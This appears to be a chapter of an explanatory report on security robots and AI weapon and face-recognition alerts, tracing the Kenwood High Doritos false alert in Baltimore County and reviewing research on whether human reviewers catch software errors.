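Dublin and New York are part of a wider pattern. At least 13 of at least 21 security-robot deployments had ended, according to a count in 404 Media in August 2026. Proof News, a nonprofit outlet, produced the count by contacting contract holders and searching news articles. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations.

Many customers evidently tried a robot and decided not to keep it, but these figures are not a failure rate. The search probably missed unpublicised robots on private sites, whether or not they were successful, and some of the programmes were pilots that ended on schedule.

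San Antonio International Airport tested a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024 and then declined a one-year lease costing $21,000, more because the robot wasn't useful enough than because it made any dramatic mistake. A spokesperson told Proof News that the robot did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded. It also struggled to scan badges and find its way around. A robot saves little labour if staff still have to go and investigate, even if its cameras work well.

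In Salem, Oregon, three robots from another company, Daxbot, patrolled a parking garage and shared number plates and photographs of rule-breaking vehicles with police. The city ended the three-month pilot in April 2026, saying it had no further funding. Complaints about the garage have fallen sharply since then, but a police sergeant could not say whether the robots or new traffic-calming devices were responsible.

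A Daxbot at a business campus in Tempe, Arizona, ordered a visitor, Adam Pioth, to leave. Pioth told Proof News that the robots later stopped shouting at him and would just pause, look and move on. It is unclear whether software or a remote employee chose to give the order, or who decided to stop the shouting. Without a record of these choices, the campus could not show that a human made them.

Knightscope has responded by adding people. In 2026 it bought Event Risk, a nationwide security guard firm. Knightscope's chief executive, William Santana Li, told Proof News that neither technology nor people can do everything, but that "the combination can be very powerful." *Knightscope Details K7 Rollout Plans, Security Integration Challenges* (Bosch, 2026) reports that in November executives again described a strategy of combining autonomous technology with traditional guards.

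An on-site guard could make alerts much safer by going to look at the person the software flagged, and perhaps speaking to them, before anyone calls armed officers.

But under this model one company could sell the robot, employ the remote reviewer and supply the guard. The reviewer and the guard would then both work for a company with a commercial interest in making the system look reliable. A customer wanting an independent check would need its own record of alerts and outcomes. There is no public evidence yet on whether Knightscope's combination of remote review and guards catches more false alerts than remote review alone.

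### Robots that issue warnings themselves

The clearest exceptions to Observer's claim come from China, one of the countries it cites in support. In Hangzhou, 15 wheeled traffic robots identify e-bike riders without helmets, pedestrians crossing against the lights and vehicles stopping over marked lines, and warn the offenders directly. The robots operate from 7 a.m. to 6 p.m. without remote control, according to AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report. Police can monitor and dispatch them from a central platform, but no officer has to approve a warning.

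The manufacturer, SUPCON, says the robots issued more than 170,000 warnings between May and August 2026 and recognise violations with over 95 per cent accuracy. If 5 per cent of the warnings were wrong, the robots reprimanded people by mistake about 8,500 times. The number could be higher if few riders break the rules, because of the base-rate effect described earlier. Reuters could not verify the company's figures, and Hangzhou's traffic police did not respond to its questions.

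This may still be a reasonable use of automation. A mistaken reminder to wear a helmet does little harm, and having a person approve 170,000 reminders would be expensive. Popa (2026) reports in *China’s robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you* that the robots cannot stop anyone and that enforcement remains with human officers. But a robot that classifies a rider as an offender and rebukes her in public does more than observe, so the claim is defensible only if it means that people keep the decisions about coercion.

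Having an officer nearby does not necessarily mean that someone checks the robot's warnings. People's Daily Online's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) describes a Hangzhou police officer directing traffic on one side of a junction while a robot works on the other. The officer could step in if the robot caused confusion or somebody became angry, but an officer busy with rush-hour traffic is unlikely to check whether each warning is correct.

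In a pilot in Changsha, a robot patrols, directs traffic and warns riders by itself, but notifies officers of accidents or quarrels, according to HuffPost Greece's *Ρομπότ τροχονόμος στη Κίνα*. This division makes sense if the notifications are reliable, because handling a quarrel takes more judgement than warning a rider about a missing helmet. No public record shows how often the system mistakes a loud conversation for a quarrel, or what officers do before they intervene.

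Chinese police were still adding robots in late 2026. One began directing traffic alongside officers in Jingzhou on 3 October, according to People's Daily Online's *Smart traffic police robot directs traffic in Jingzhou, C China's Hubei* (2026). *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) describes humanoid robots that patrolled preset routes at the marathon on 1 November, looked for pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles cutting in, and automatically broadcast safety advice. Most of that account comes from the manufacturer, DEEP Robotics, and it does not cover who monitored the robots or how often they were wrong.

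### Dubai and Singapore

Dubai police have used a patrol robot since October 2025 at Global Village, an entertainment complex, where it moves through crowds by itself and sends all-round video to a control centre. Its supervision is hard to assess because no public record shows whether it raises threat alerts or how staff handle them. Observer treats the robot as a case in which humans make the decisions, but video can reach a control centre without anyone watching it.

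Singapore is still developing its police humanoids. Officials aim to have them helping with dangerous police work and prison duties in 2028, according to CNN Indonesia's *Singapura Bakal Punya Polisi Robot Humanoid AI 2028 Nanti* (2026). C5N's *Seguridad versión 4.0* reports that prototypes are learning to search cells for contraband and collect evidence after explosions, and that the first real operation depends on safety and reliability tests. Human officers are supposed to keep decisions that require judgement, empathy or discretion. Cell searches will test that division, because a robot that reports a hidden weapon has already made a judgement that could lead guards to use force against a prisoner.

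## Who did what when software mistook a bag of chips for a gun?

On 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn handcuffed four teenagers at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, because software had mistaken a bag of Doritos for a gun. Unlike any alert from the robot programmes described so far, this false alert can be traced from the camera to the police in public records.

The alert came from a fixed security camera, not a robot. It went to reviewers at the vendor, monitors working for the site owner, and police officers who relied on what others told them. A patrol robot's alert would go to the same kinds of people.

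The software, Omnilert Gun Detect, scans video from a site's existing cameras for visible guns. The Baltimore Sun's *Baltimore County Schools adds $2.66M technology purporting to detect guns using AI* (2023) reports that no other company bid for the contract and that Omnilert acknowledged its product had not yet faced an active shooter at a customer's site. Omnilert (2023) called the project the largest of its kind in the United States and advertised human verification as part of the product.

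### Nineteen minutes

Taki Allen, 16, was waiting outside the school with three friends for a ride home from football practice. The table combines the official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) with details from the students' lawsuit, as reported in International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* (2026).

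| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Just before 7:04 p.m. | The software flags the object in Allen's hand with 90 per cent confidence, and Omnilert's reviewers approve the alert | Lawsuit; Omnilert confirms the approval |
| 7:04 | The alert goes out for review | Official timeline |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two school safety officials and a police officer who works with schools review the alert and cancel it | Official timeline |
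| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct | Official timeline |
| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers | Lawsuit |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Official timeline |

The lawsuit says that at least six police cars came, and that officers ordered all four boys to their knees, handcuffed them and searched them. Officers spotted the Doritos bag in a bin about three minutes after detaining them, according to PC Gamer's *Multiple police cars showed up to a school*. As the officers left, one allegedly thanked the boys for not running away, because running "would have been a real problem".

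### What each person knew and could have stopped

Omnilert's reviewers had the first chance to stop the alert. A company spokesperson, Blake Mitchell, told The Baltimore Banner that the reviewers approved the image because it "closely resembled a gun being held" and forwarded it within seconds. Mitchell said it still looked like a gun to most people, even once they knew it wasn't one. Police showed Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips. Omnilert has declined to release it, citing its privacy policy, so the public cannot judge how understandable the mistake was.

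The three officials who checked next correctly concluded within about two minutes that there was no gun. They may have had better evidence, since Omnilert sent the school district a short video as well as the image its reviewers had approved. Reviewers at VOLT, a competitor, watch a few seconds of video from before and after each flagged moment, according to Education Week (2025). That could help when an object is unclear in a still image but the person's movements show what it is.

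Once the officials cancelled the alert, the system automatically notified everyone who had received it. The officials could also have phoned the principal, but the district's procedure called for no further safety action after a cancellation.

The principal had the alert only because of an earlier decision about who should receive it. According to the lawsuit, the district had set up the system to notify administrators and police as soon as Omnilert's reviewers approved an alert, before the district's own specialists had checked it. The district says it sends these messages to other staff only "for awareness purposes", but a message about a possible gun at a school is still an implied recommendation to act.

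The school resource officer could have learned of the cancellation by calling the district's safety office, but because it was after school hours, he called the precinct. The lawsuit says he also forwarded a screenshot the principal had sent him. UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which relays a report by Ars Technica, says the principal's message to him mentioned that the object might not be a weapon. If so, that doubt had been lost by the time officers arrived looking for an armed person.

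One of the police department's own officers had helped to cancel the alert 15 minutes before the alleged dispatch time, but apparently nobody handling the precinct's call checked with him. The department later said that its officers responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time". This may be a fair defence of the officers who were sent, but it doesn't explain why the department gave them a report that one of its staff knew to be wrong.

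How much those officers knew is also disputed. In *AI mistook a bag of chips for a gun*, Kelleher quotes the students' lawyer, Len Kamdang, as saying that all the officers had photos of a boy holding the bag. WMAR-2 News reports that the lawsuit also alleges they did not review the picture before drawing their guns. If both claims are true, the officers could have questioned the report before they confronted anyone.

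### Did the principal override the cancellation?

The official timeline shows that the principal, Catherine Smith, reported the alert at least 11 minutes after the three officials had cancelled it, but does not show that she knew about the cancellation. According to WMAR-2 News, the lawsuit alleges that Smith overrode the cancellation, and the students' lawyer, Lon Engel, has questioned whether she had the authority to do so. International Business Times UK describes a weaker allegation, that she did not acknowledge the cancellation notice.

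Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving complaints about the system and gave a different explanation in November 2025. Smith had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The inspector warned that zooming in on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message", according to the Baltimore Banner, which quoted the report. Smith told investigators that she noticed the cancellation only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and heard from police that they had cleared the grounds.

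This account is plausible, but it depends heavily on Smith's own recollection. According to texts quoted in the lawsuit, when the school resource officer told her after the search that the object was a bag of chips, she replied, "Bwahahaha, thanks for checking". The reply was callous, but it is consistent with her having thought until then that the object might be a gun. Phone records might settle the matter if the case reaches the stage where the parties exchange evidence. On the current evidence, Smith more likely missed the cancellation than knowingly defied it.

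"Override" is also misleading because the alert stayed cancelled in the software. Smith contacted the police through a separate route that the cancellation did not block.

It was also not clear to everyone that Smith had broken a rule. The district's spokesperson, Gboyinde Onijala, first said that Smith had followed protocol by alerting the school resource officer, then said that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff. The Public Justice Center (2025), a legal advocacy group, called for the district to hold Smith "fully accountable", including by dismissing her if warranted, and for an independent investigation of the whole chain of decisions. Julian Jones, a county councilman and former fire chief, said in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County schools to retrain staff after AI gun-detection system flub* that very bad outcomes involve "multiple failure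 points".

### What the state inspector found

Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department. The inspector recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The report also warned that the district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

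The practice in Charles County, Maryland, suggests that sending alerts to fewer people can work. Omnilert's alerts there go only to the school district's security team. The team's director, Jason Stoddard, told The Baltimore Banner that "Principals are not security experts". His team can still send a principal a picture and ask who the student is, without asking the principal to assess a weapon. Onijala pointed out that Baltimore County has many more students, so one central team there would have more alerts to handle.

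District officials told the inspector that principals and other administrators had received in-person training before the system went live. The inspector could not verify this because the district provided no attendance logs. UA.News reports that the inspector said Smith had received no Omnilert training. The inspector recommended training executive staff and police twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and police in November 2025. Training should help, but even trained people will sometimes miss a cancellation that is easy to overlook on a phone.

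The inspector found no racial bias in the software. According to The Baltimore Banner, the software responds to a moving object and does not consider race or gender. But software that does not use race as an input could still make more mistakes about dark-skinned people's hands or clothing, perhaps because of the images used to train it. Testing for that would require comparing false alerts across groups of students. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, has also asked whether Smith would have contacted the police about white students, which no finding about the software can show.

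The inspector and the vendor disagree about what caused the alert. Omnilert blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen held it. The inspector reported that the system reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand and did not detect the bag as a threat. To prevent similar mistakes, engineers would need to know which explanation is right.

### Why "fewer than 1 per cent" is not a false-alert rate

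The inspector also reported that, of the thousands of alerts since 2023, fewer than 1 per cent required staff to contact the police. News outlets have turned this into a much stronger claim. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports that 99 per cent of alerts were false positives, and WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* reports that the lawsuit cites a similar figure from the inspector's report.

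But an alert can be correct and still not require a call to the police. If the camera films a police officer's holstered gun, the software has correctly detected a gun, but staff have no reason to report it. Similarly, the cleaning equipment in the French trials was real but of no interest. The inspector's figure is also based on staff decisions, so it doesn't show what each flagged object turned out to be.

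Stoddard's claim that Charles County has had no false positives needs the same caution. He also described contacting parents when the software flagged children playing with toy weapons. Those alerts are false positives if the term means an alert about a threat that does not exist, so he is probably counting only alerts that led to an unnecessary response.

Most of Baltimore County's alerts may well have been false, since real guns are rare in schools. Engel told WMAR-2 News that the county has 12 false positives a day. Across the 9,500 cameras the inspector counted, that would be about one per camera every two years. So even if a system rarely makes a mistake at any one camera, staff can still receive a dozen false alerts a day, any of which they could mishandle.

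### The students' lawsuit

The four students sued on 17 November 2026 in Baltimore County Circuit Court. According to International Business Times UK, the defendants are Omnilert, Baltimore County, its Board of Education, Smith, police officers and Eric Knox, the district's executive director of school safety. Knox was one of the three officials who correctly cancelled the alert. He may be a defendant because he is also responsible for wider safety procedures, since the students object to the training and protocols as well as the decisions made that evening.

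The students allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment, negligence and gross negligence, and they want compensatory and punitive damages. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag* reports that they also want the court to bar the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and protocols. The request implies that the district can fix how it handles alerts. No court has ruled on the allegations.

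Omnilert's tone has changed since the incident. In October 2025 the company said its involvement had ended when the alert was marked as resolved and that "the system operated as designed", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*. The district's then superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the program "did what it was supposed to do". After the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised and said the incident should not have happened, but still said the failure came after the alert was cancelled. TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026) reported on 19 November that the company planned to respond in court and that the district still used Omnilert in all its schools.

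The company's defence is partly right, because people did catch the software's mistake in time. But Omnilert's own reviewers had endorsed that mistake, and the company sells human verification as part of its service. If "the system" includes those reviewers, one of its safeguards failed.

### The gun that Omnilert missed

Omnilert faces another lawsuit, this one over missing a real gun. On 22 January 2025, a 17-year-old opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. The school had Omnilert's software, which raised no alert before the shooting. Antonyous Henin, a student whom the gunman shot in the arm, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026.

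Henin accuses Omnilert of product liability, negligent misrepresentation and breaking Tennessee's consumer protection law, and accuses the installer of negligence, according to NewsChannel 5. In his complaint, he cites marketing that promised to detect guns "before a shot is fired" and with "unparalleled reliability". He says Omnilert removed some of this language after the shooting and added warnings about false alerts. The lawyer Timothy Pastore argues in Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026) that Omnilert could be liable for failing to disclose the product's limits even if the software worked as designed.

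The school district and Omnilert gave different explanations for the missed gun. A spokesperson for the Nashville district said, according to the complaint, that the gunman "wasn't close enough to get an accurate read". Omnilert told WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting* that the district had put the software on only about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the cafeteria camera was pointing at a different part of the room. The company believes the gunman kept the weapon hidden until he was in the cafeteria. It also says the same camera later detected guns drawn by police. This is good evidence that the software was running, but not that it could have seen the gunman.

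A more sensitive alert threshold might have caught the gun if it was visible but too far away, but no threshold would have helped if the camera never filmed it. Nashville's schools have since put Omnilert on more cameras and added weapon screening from another company, Evolv. David Riedman, who maintains a database of school shootings, doubts that the money should go to detection. Futurism's *Company Behind AI School Surveillance System in Major Trouble* reports that he told Ars Technica he had never seen a school shooting "where there was a lack of notification".

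Fear of another Antioch makes false alerts easier to excuse. Omnilert defended its handling of the Kenwood alert by saying that it sends anything that could be a firearm to human reviewers, because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". If reviewers and principals believe this, reviewers will approve doubtful images and principals will call the police before they are sure. Both can reasonably expect more blame for ignoring a gun than for reporting a bag of chips. The Kenwood lawsuit could change that by making false alerts expensive too.

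Reducing false alerts does not always mean missing more guns, and tolerating more false alerts does not always mean catching more. If Omnilert's account of Antioch is correct, tolerating more false alerts would not have prevented that shooting. Baltimore County could have prevented the confrontation at Kenwood without making the software less sensitive to guns, for example by requiring the school resource officer to check with the safety office before calling the precinct. This would delay the response to a real gun only by the length of a phone call. It would also be safer than insisting, as Omnilert does, that a cancelled alert must stay cancelled, because the officials who cancel an alert can be wrong too, and a principal or police officer with new evidence needs a way to tell them.

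## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

People catch many of a machine's mistakes, but they do worst when a harmless object or an innocent person closely resembles what the software is meant to detect. They also reject some correct alerts. Their success depends heavily on whether they have evidence besides the picture that misled the software, and whether they form their own view before they see the software's result.

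Most of the evidence comes from face recognition, military target identification and the courts, not from patrol robots. The face-matching experiments apply best to patrol robots because their participants, like people reviewing a robot's alerts, judge pictures that software has selected for a resemblance.

### Trusting alerts too much or too little

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on a wrong alert despite evidence against it, as when a reviewer approves a clear picture of a phone because it is labeled "firearm." An omission error is overlooking a threat because the software did not flag it, as when a guard stops watching the cameras, trusting the software to flag any gun, and misses a man carrying one. A vendor's reviewer who sees only flagged images cannot catch a gun the software misses, as happened at Antioch High School.

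The opposite failure is alert fatigue, in which people who get frequent false alerts learn to ignore true ones too. The psychologists Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens, who studied people operating simulated drones, distinguished compliance from reliance. Compliance means responding when the system raises an alert. Reliance means doing other work while the system is silent, on the assumption that nothing is wrong. False alerts mainly weaken compliance, and missed threats mainly weaken reliance.

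| | Person trusts the software too much | Person trusts the software too little |
|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alert | Approves a false alert (commission error) | Dismisses a real threat (alert fatigue) |
| Software stays silent | Overlooks a threat (omission error) | Spends time watching everything anyway |

This makes the alert threshold harder to set than the arithmetic alone suggests. A police force that lowers the threshold to catch more guns might send its reviewers so many false alerts that they dismiss a real one.

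Alert fatigue is partly a sensible response to frequent false alerts. If 9 per cent of alerts are correct, as in the earlier example, a reviewer who dismissed every alert without looking would be right 91 per cent of the time but would miss every gun. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's performance, and an employer has to measure separately how many false alerts the reviewer catches and how many true ones the reviewer passes on.

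Both failures can occur in the same workplace. The Peppermill Casino in Reno, Nevada, uses software that checks visitors' faces against those of people it has banned. Biometric Update's *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* cites a sworn declaration in which a former security officer said that up to half of the alerts on his shifts were false and that staff regularly joked about them. The casino's security director put the false-positive rate at about 10 per cent. The former officer also described constant pressure to make arrests because of alerts. Staff can evidently distrust a system and still act on its alerts if their employer expects them to.

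### Green's survey of human oversight

Green (2022) makes the broadest case against relying on reviewers in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other texts that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 require that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green compared these requirements with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably meet them.

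Policies on meaningful oversight generally call for a person who can overrule the algorithm, understands how it works and does not depend on it. Green found problems with all three. People who can overrule an algorithm often do so when it is right. Explanations sometimes make them trust wrong recommendations more. Automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output. The finding about explanations is a reason for caution about the patrol-robot software that Zhou and colleagues tested, since most of the police professionals who tried it welcomed its explanations.

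Green's conclusion may be too pessimistic for threat alerts, because a reviewer can often see whether an object is a gun. Much of his evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check by eye, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. But he also cites a study of live face recognition in London, where police had to compare what they saw with a picture. They judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

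He wants agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm, partly because he thinks weak oversight shifts blame onto the overseer. He doesn't propose leaving decisions to machines.

### Experiments with wrong advice and false matches

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, tested 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army officer academy, on a task similar to a reviewer's. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. An AI system or a human analyst then usually offered an opinion, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young, university-educated civilians from several countries who had taken the same test in 2022.

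In the easier rounds, the picture was detailed enough for participants to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong in these rounds, cadets switched to its answer about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent. These figures are adjusted for age, practice scores and several other differences. The paper's headline figures are lower, at 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, because they also count trials in which the AI was right. Military training may explain why cadets switched less often, but cadets differ from civilians in many other ways.

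Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. Judging by the number of trials, this figure seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had no reason to switch, so it probably doesn't show severe distrust of the AI.

How the researchers described the adviser had a clearer effect. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of trials when told it had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told it was still in testing. The researchers regard this as well-calibrated trust, but the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right in the experiment. A vendor's assurances could similarly make reviewers trust alerts more, even if the alerts were no better.

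Real reviewers may be easier to mislead than these cadets, who committed to an answer before they heard the advice. Someone reviewing a threat alert usually learns the software's answer first. The experiment also did not test omission errors.

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested people on mistakes made by current face-recognition software. The researchers used four commercial systems to find pairs of photographs of different people that the software would accept as a match. Each of 801 untrained volunteers then judged 12 pairs, nine of different people and three of the same person.

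The volunteers had good photographs and no time limit, and they did not know the software's decision. They still accepted 8.5 per cent of the false matches from the loosest of three ranges of security settings and 21 per cent of those from the strictest. They recognised only 67 per cent of the true matches, although the researchers had chosen difficult ones.

Stricter settings produce fewer false matches, but the people they wrongly match look more alike. Strict settings can still be worthwhile, because the strictest range contained about a hundredth as many false matches as the loosest, while the share that fooled the volunteers was only two and a half times as high.

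These results suggest that the reviewer in the earlier worked example was rather good. That reviewer multiplied the odds that an alert was correct by 9.5, whereas the volunteers would have multiplied them by about eight in the loosest range and three in the strictest. If someone reviewing gun alerts did only as well as the volunteers did in the strictest range, one review would raise precision from 9 per cent to about 23 per cent, rather than to 47 per cent.

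Recognising a gun is a different task from matching faces, and trained reviewers would probably do better than these volunteers. But they might have only a few seconds to judge a blurred image that the software has already labelled "firearm". Edakoth and colleagues also found that some systems' mistakes fooled people nearly twice as often as those of other systems with similar accuracy. A police force choosing between vendors should therefore test each system together with the people who will review its alerts.

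### What officers do when they hear "gun"

If the reviewer approves a false alert, the officer who meets the person may still notice the mistake. Paul Taylor, a criminologist at the University of Colorado Denver, tested how well officers catch such mistakes when a dispatcher has misinformed them. According to the university's account, *Police shootings linked to inaccurate dispatch information* (2020), officers in a simulator carried laser guns and responded to a man on a large screen. Inlander's *Study* reports a sample of 306 serving officers from 18 agencies.

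All the officers heard a call about a possible trespasser. Taylor randomly assigned some of them to hear an update about what the man was holding. In one version of the video, the man then quickly pulled a mobile phone from his pocket.

| What the dispatcher added | Officers who shot the man with the phone |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 28% |
| He "appeared to be holding a gun" | 62% |
| He "appeared to be talking on a cellphone" | 6% |

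The false report of a gun more than doubled the share of officers who fired. The officers seemed unaware of its influence. When Taylor asked them afterwards why they had or hadn't fired, many mentioned the movement of the man's hand, and none mentioned the dispatcher's information.

The dispatcher in Taylor's study said only that the man *appeared* to have a gun, but this wording did not keep officers open-minded. That is the most worrying detail for threat alerts, because a vendor might hope that a similar phrase, "possible firearm", is cautious enough to do so. Taylor's results also cast doubt on treating the officer as an independent final check.

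The 62 per cent figure does not predict what would happen in a car park, because every man in these videos reached suddenly into his pocket. Many real people would stand still, as the Kenwood students did when officers detained them. Taylor recommends tactics that give officers more time.

Correct messages also helped in the experiment, where far fewer officers fired after hearing "cellphone" than after hearing nothing about an object. If police are already responding to an emergency call, a reviewer who recognises the phone should tell them, as the drone operator in Chula Vista did with the lighter. But a mistaken reassurance might slow an officer's reaction to a real gun.

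Other research also suggests that dispatch messages shape what officers do. In a study by Gillooly of calls about mental health and public assault, quoted by the Council on Criminal Justice (2024), officers were about 42 percentage points more likely to code a call as high priority at the scene if the dispatch centre had already done so. Forepaugh's thesis, *Implicit Attitudes, Explicit Attitudes, and Priming* (2020), used simulations and found that the threat in the dispatch message mattered more to the decision than the suspect's race.

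### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters for a theft he did not commit. Face-recognition software had found similarities between grainy surveillance footage and his expired driving licence photo. Police held him for 30 hours, according to Free Press.

Human checks failed more than once in the Williams case. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026) report in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* that the software listed 243 candidates and an examiner chose the one ranked ninth. A witness then picked Williams from a set of photographs. The examiner did not simply accept the software's first choice, but every face on the list was there because it resembled the thief's, so even someone judging carefully could easily choose an innocent man.

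Williams sued the Detroit police in 2021 and settled in 2024. Yu and Wessler of the American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, explain that Detroit officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a photo lineup. Officers need other evidence because the rule treats the witness's choice as too dependent on the software's to count as separate confirmation.

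Argueta and colleagues tested whether this distrust of lineups is justified. Their participants studied photographs of a man and then tried to find him in sets of six. In some sets, the researchers replaced the man with his closest lookalike from a database of 500, 5,000 or about 24,000 police photographs. As the database grew, participants became more likely to pick the lookalike and more confident in their mistake. Real police databases can contain tens of millions of photographs.

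The same effect probably applies to guns. The more phones, tools and umbrellas a camera network scans, the more its most convincing false alert will look like a gun. A system might therefore need better human checks as it expands, even if its software stays just as accurate.

Other cases show that a second look at the same picture can add little. Maryland detectives compared a bank-fraud suspect's photograph with one of Kimberlee Williams, who has no connection to the Detroit case, and thought the two women looked alike. Williams lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland, but she spent six months in jail. Yu and Wessler say her social media posts would have shown where she was. In Florida, police defended Robert Dillon's arrest by pointing out that two witnesses had also picked his photograph, according to Biometric Update. If the software had supplied a close lookalike, the witnesses'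 agreement was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

Officers can even explain away good evidence that a match is wrong. In 2023, the Peppermill Casino's software matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. Killinger carried several identity documents in his own name, but the officer, Richard Jager, suspected that he had an accomplice at the state's motor vehicle department. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that Jager phoned his supervisor, who told him to arrest Killinger and check his fingerprints. Jager later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

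### What the number of wrongful arrests leaves out

The latest published count of known wrongful arrests in the United States after a face-recognition match is at least 16. Clare Garvie of the Policing Project gave this figure in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*, published in September 2026. The ACLU knew of at least seven in 2024 and had named 14 by April 2026. The increase could reflect wider use of the technology, closer attention from lawyers and reporters, or both.

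Counts of wrongful arrests involving face recognition also vary by source. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* gives at least nine as of March 2026, while the ACLU counted 14 a month later. The ACLU's list omits Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Kentucky arrested in 2024 and whose lawsuit survived a motion to dismiss in November 2026, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

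Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* describes a case that is hard to classify. A sex offender copied photographs from a supermarket manager's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer. The software correctly matched the photographs to the manager. A reviewer who compared the faces would have been right to approve the match, but the police would still have arrested the wrong man.

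None of these totals measures how often human review fails, because a detective who decides that a match is wrong and closes the file creates no court case to count. The 16 arrests could have followed 20 false matches, most of which the police accepted, or 20,000, nearly all of which somebody caught.

Lawsuits occasionally reveal checks that worked. Angela Lipps, from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in custody after police in Fargo, North Dakota, relied on a face match in a bank-theft case. According to her complaint, police in neighbouring West Fargo had seen the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it. In Killinger's case, a city prosecutor's office could not confirm the match and referred it to a detective, Monique Sheahan, who watched body-camera footage of the banned man and saw that he was not Killinger. Court records show that she was then ordered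 not to write a report on her conclusion.

Failures can also stay hidden, because defendants may never learn that police used face recognition. The AI Incident Database, summarising a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that Miami police ran 2,500 face-recognition searches between 2020 and 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests. Fewer than 7 per cent of defendants were told about the searches. In Britain, the privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch says the police inspectorate found forces failing to record how they use face recognition, and some officers treating match scores as entirely accurate.

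Some forces publish better figures. Police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a 2026 trial and received 209 alerts, eight of them wrong, according to Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*. The force reported an error rate of 0.0009 per cent of faces scanned. For an officer deciding whether to believe an alert, the relevant figure is the share of alerts that were wrong, about 4 per cent. Neither figure shows whether officers noticed the eight mistakes before they approached anybody.

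A police force could measure its reviewers' accuracy by recording every alert they dismiss and checking a sample. It could also mix images with known answers into the queue. This would show how many false alerts reviewers catch and how many real guns they dismiss, without waiting for a wrongful arrest.

### When people improve the results

Human review can work well. Edakoth and colleagues' untrained volunteers rejected nearly 80 per cent of the false matches even in the strictest range. Green cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by a risk-scoring algorithm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that judges often override recommendations and that some of them outperformed the algorithm. In practice, it is difficult to identify those people in advance.

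Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the power of partnership*, used data from 73 people, ranging from students to forensic face examiners, who had judged whether the two photographs in each of 84 pairs showed the same person. The researchers averaged each person's rating with a score that software had produced separately for the same pair. They measured accuracy on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

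The software alone scored 0.947. Averaging a person's ratings with the software's helped when the person was about as accurate as the software, and often when the person was somewhat less accurate, because the two made different mistakes. Adding ratings from people who scored more than 0.092 below the software usually made the result worse. When the researchers combined ratings only for people within that limit and used the software alone for the rest, the average score rose to 0.969.

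This is good evidence that a person can add something even to software that is more accurate than they are. But the participants rated independently, and the researchers weighted both ratings equally. A reviewer who sees the word "firearm" before the picture is not independent, and one who can only approve or reject cannot express doubt.

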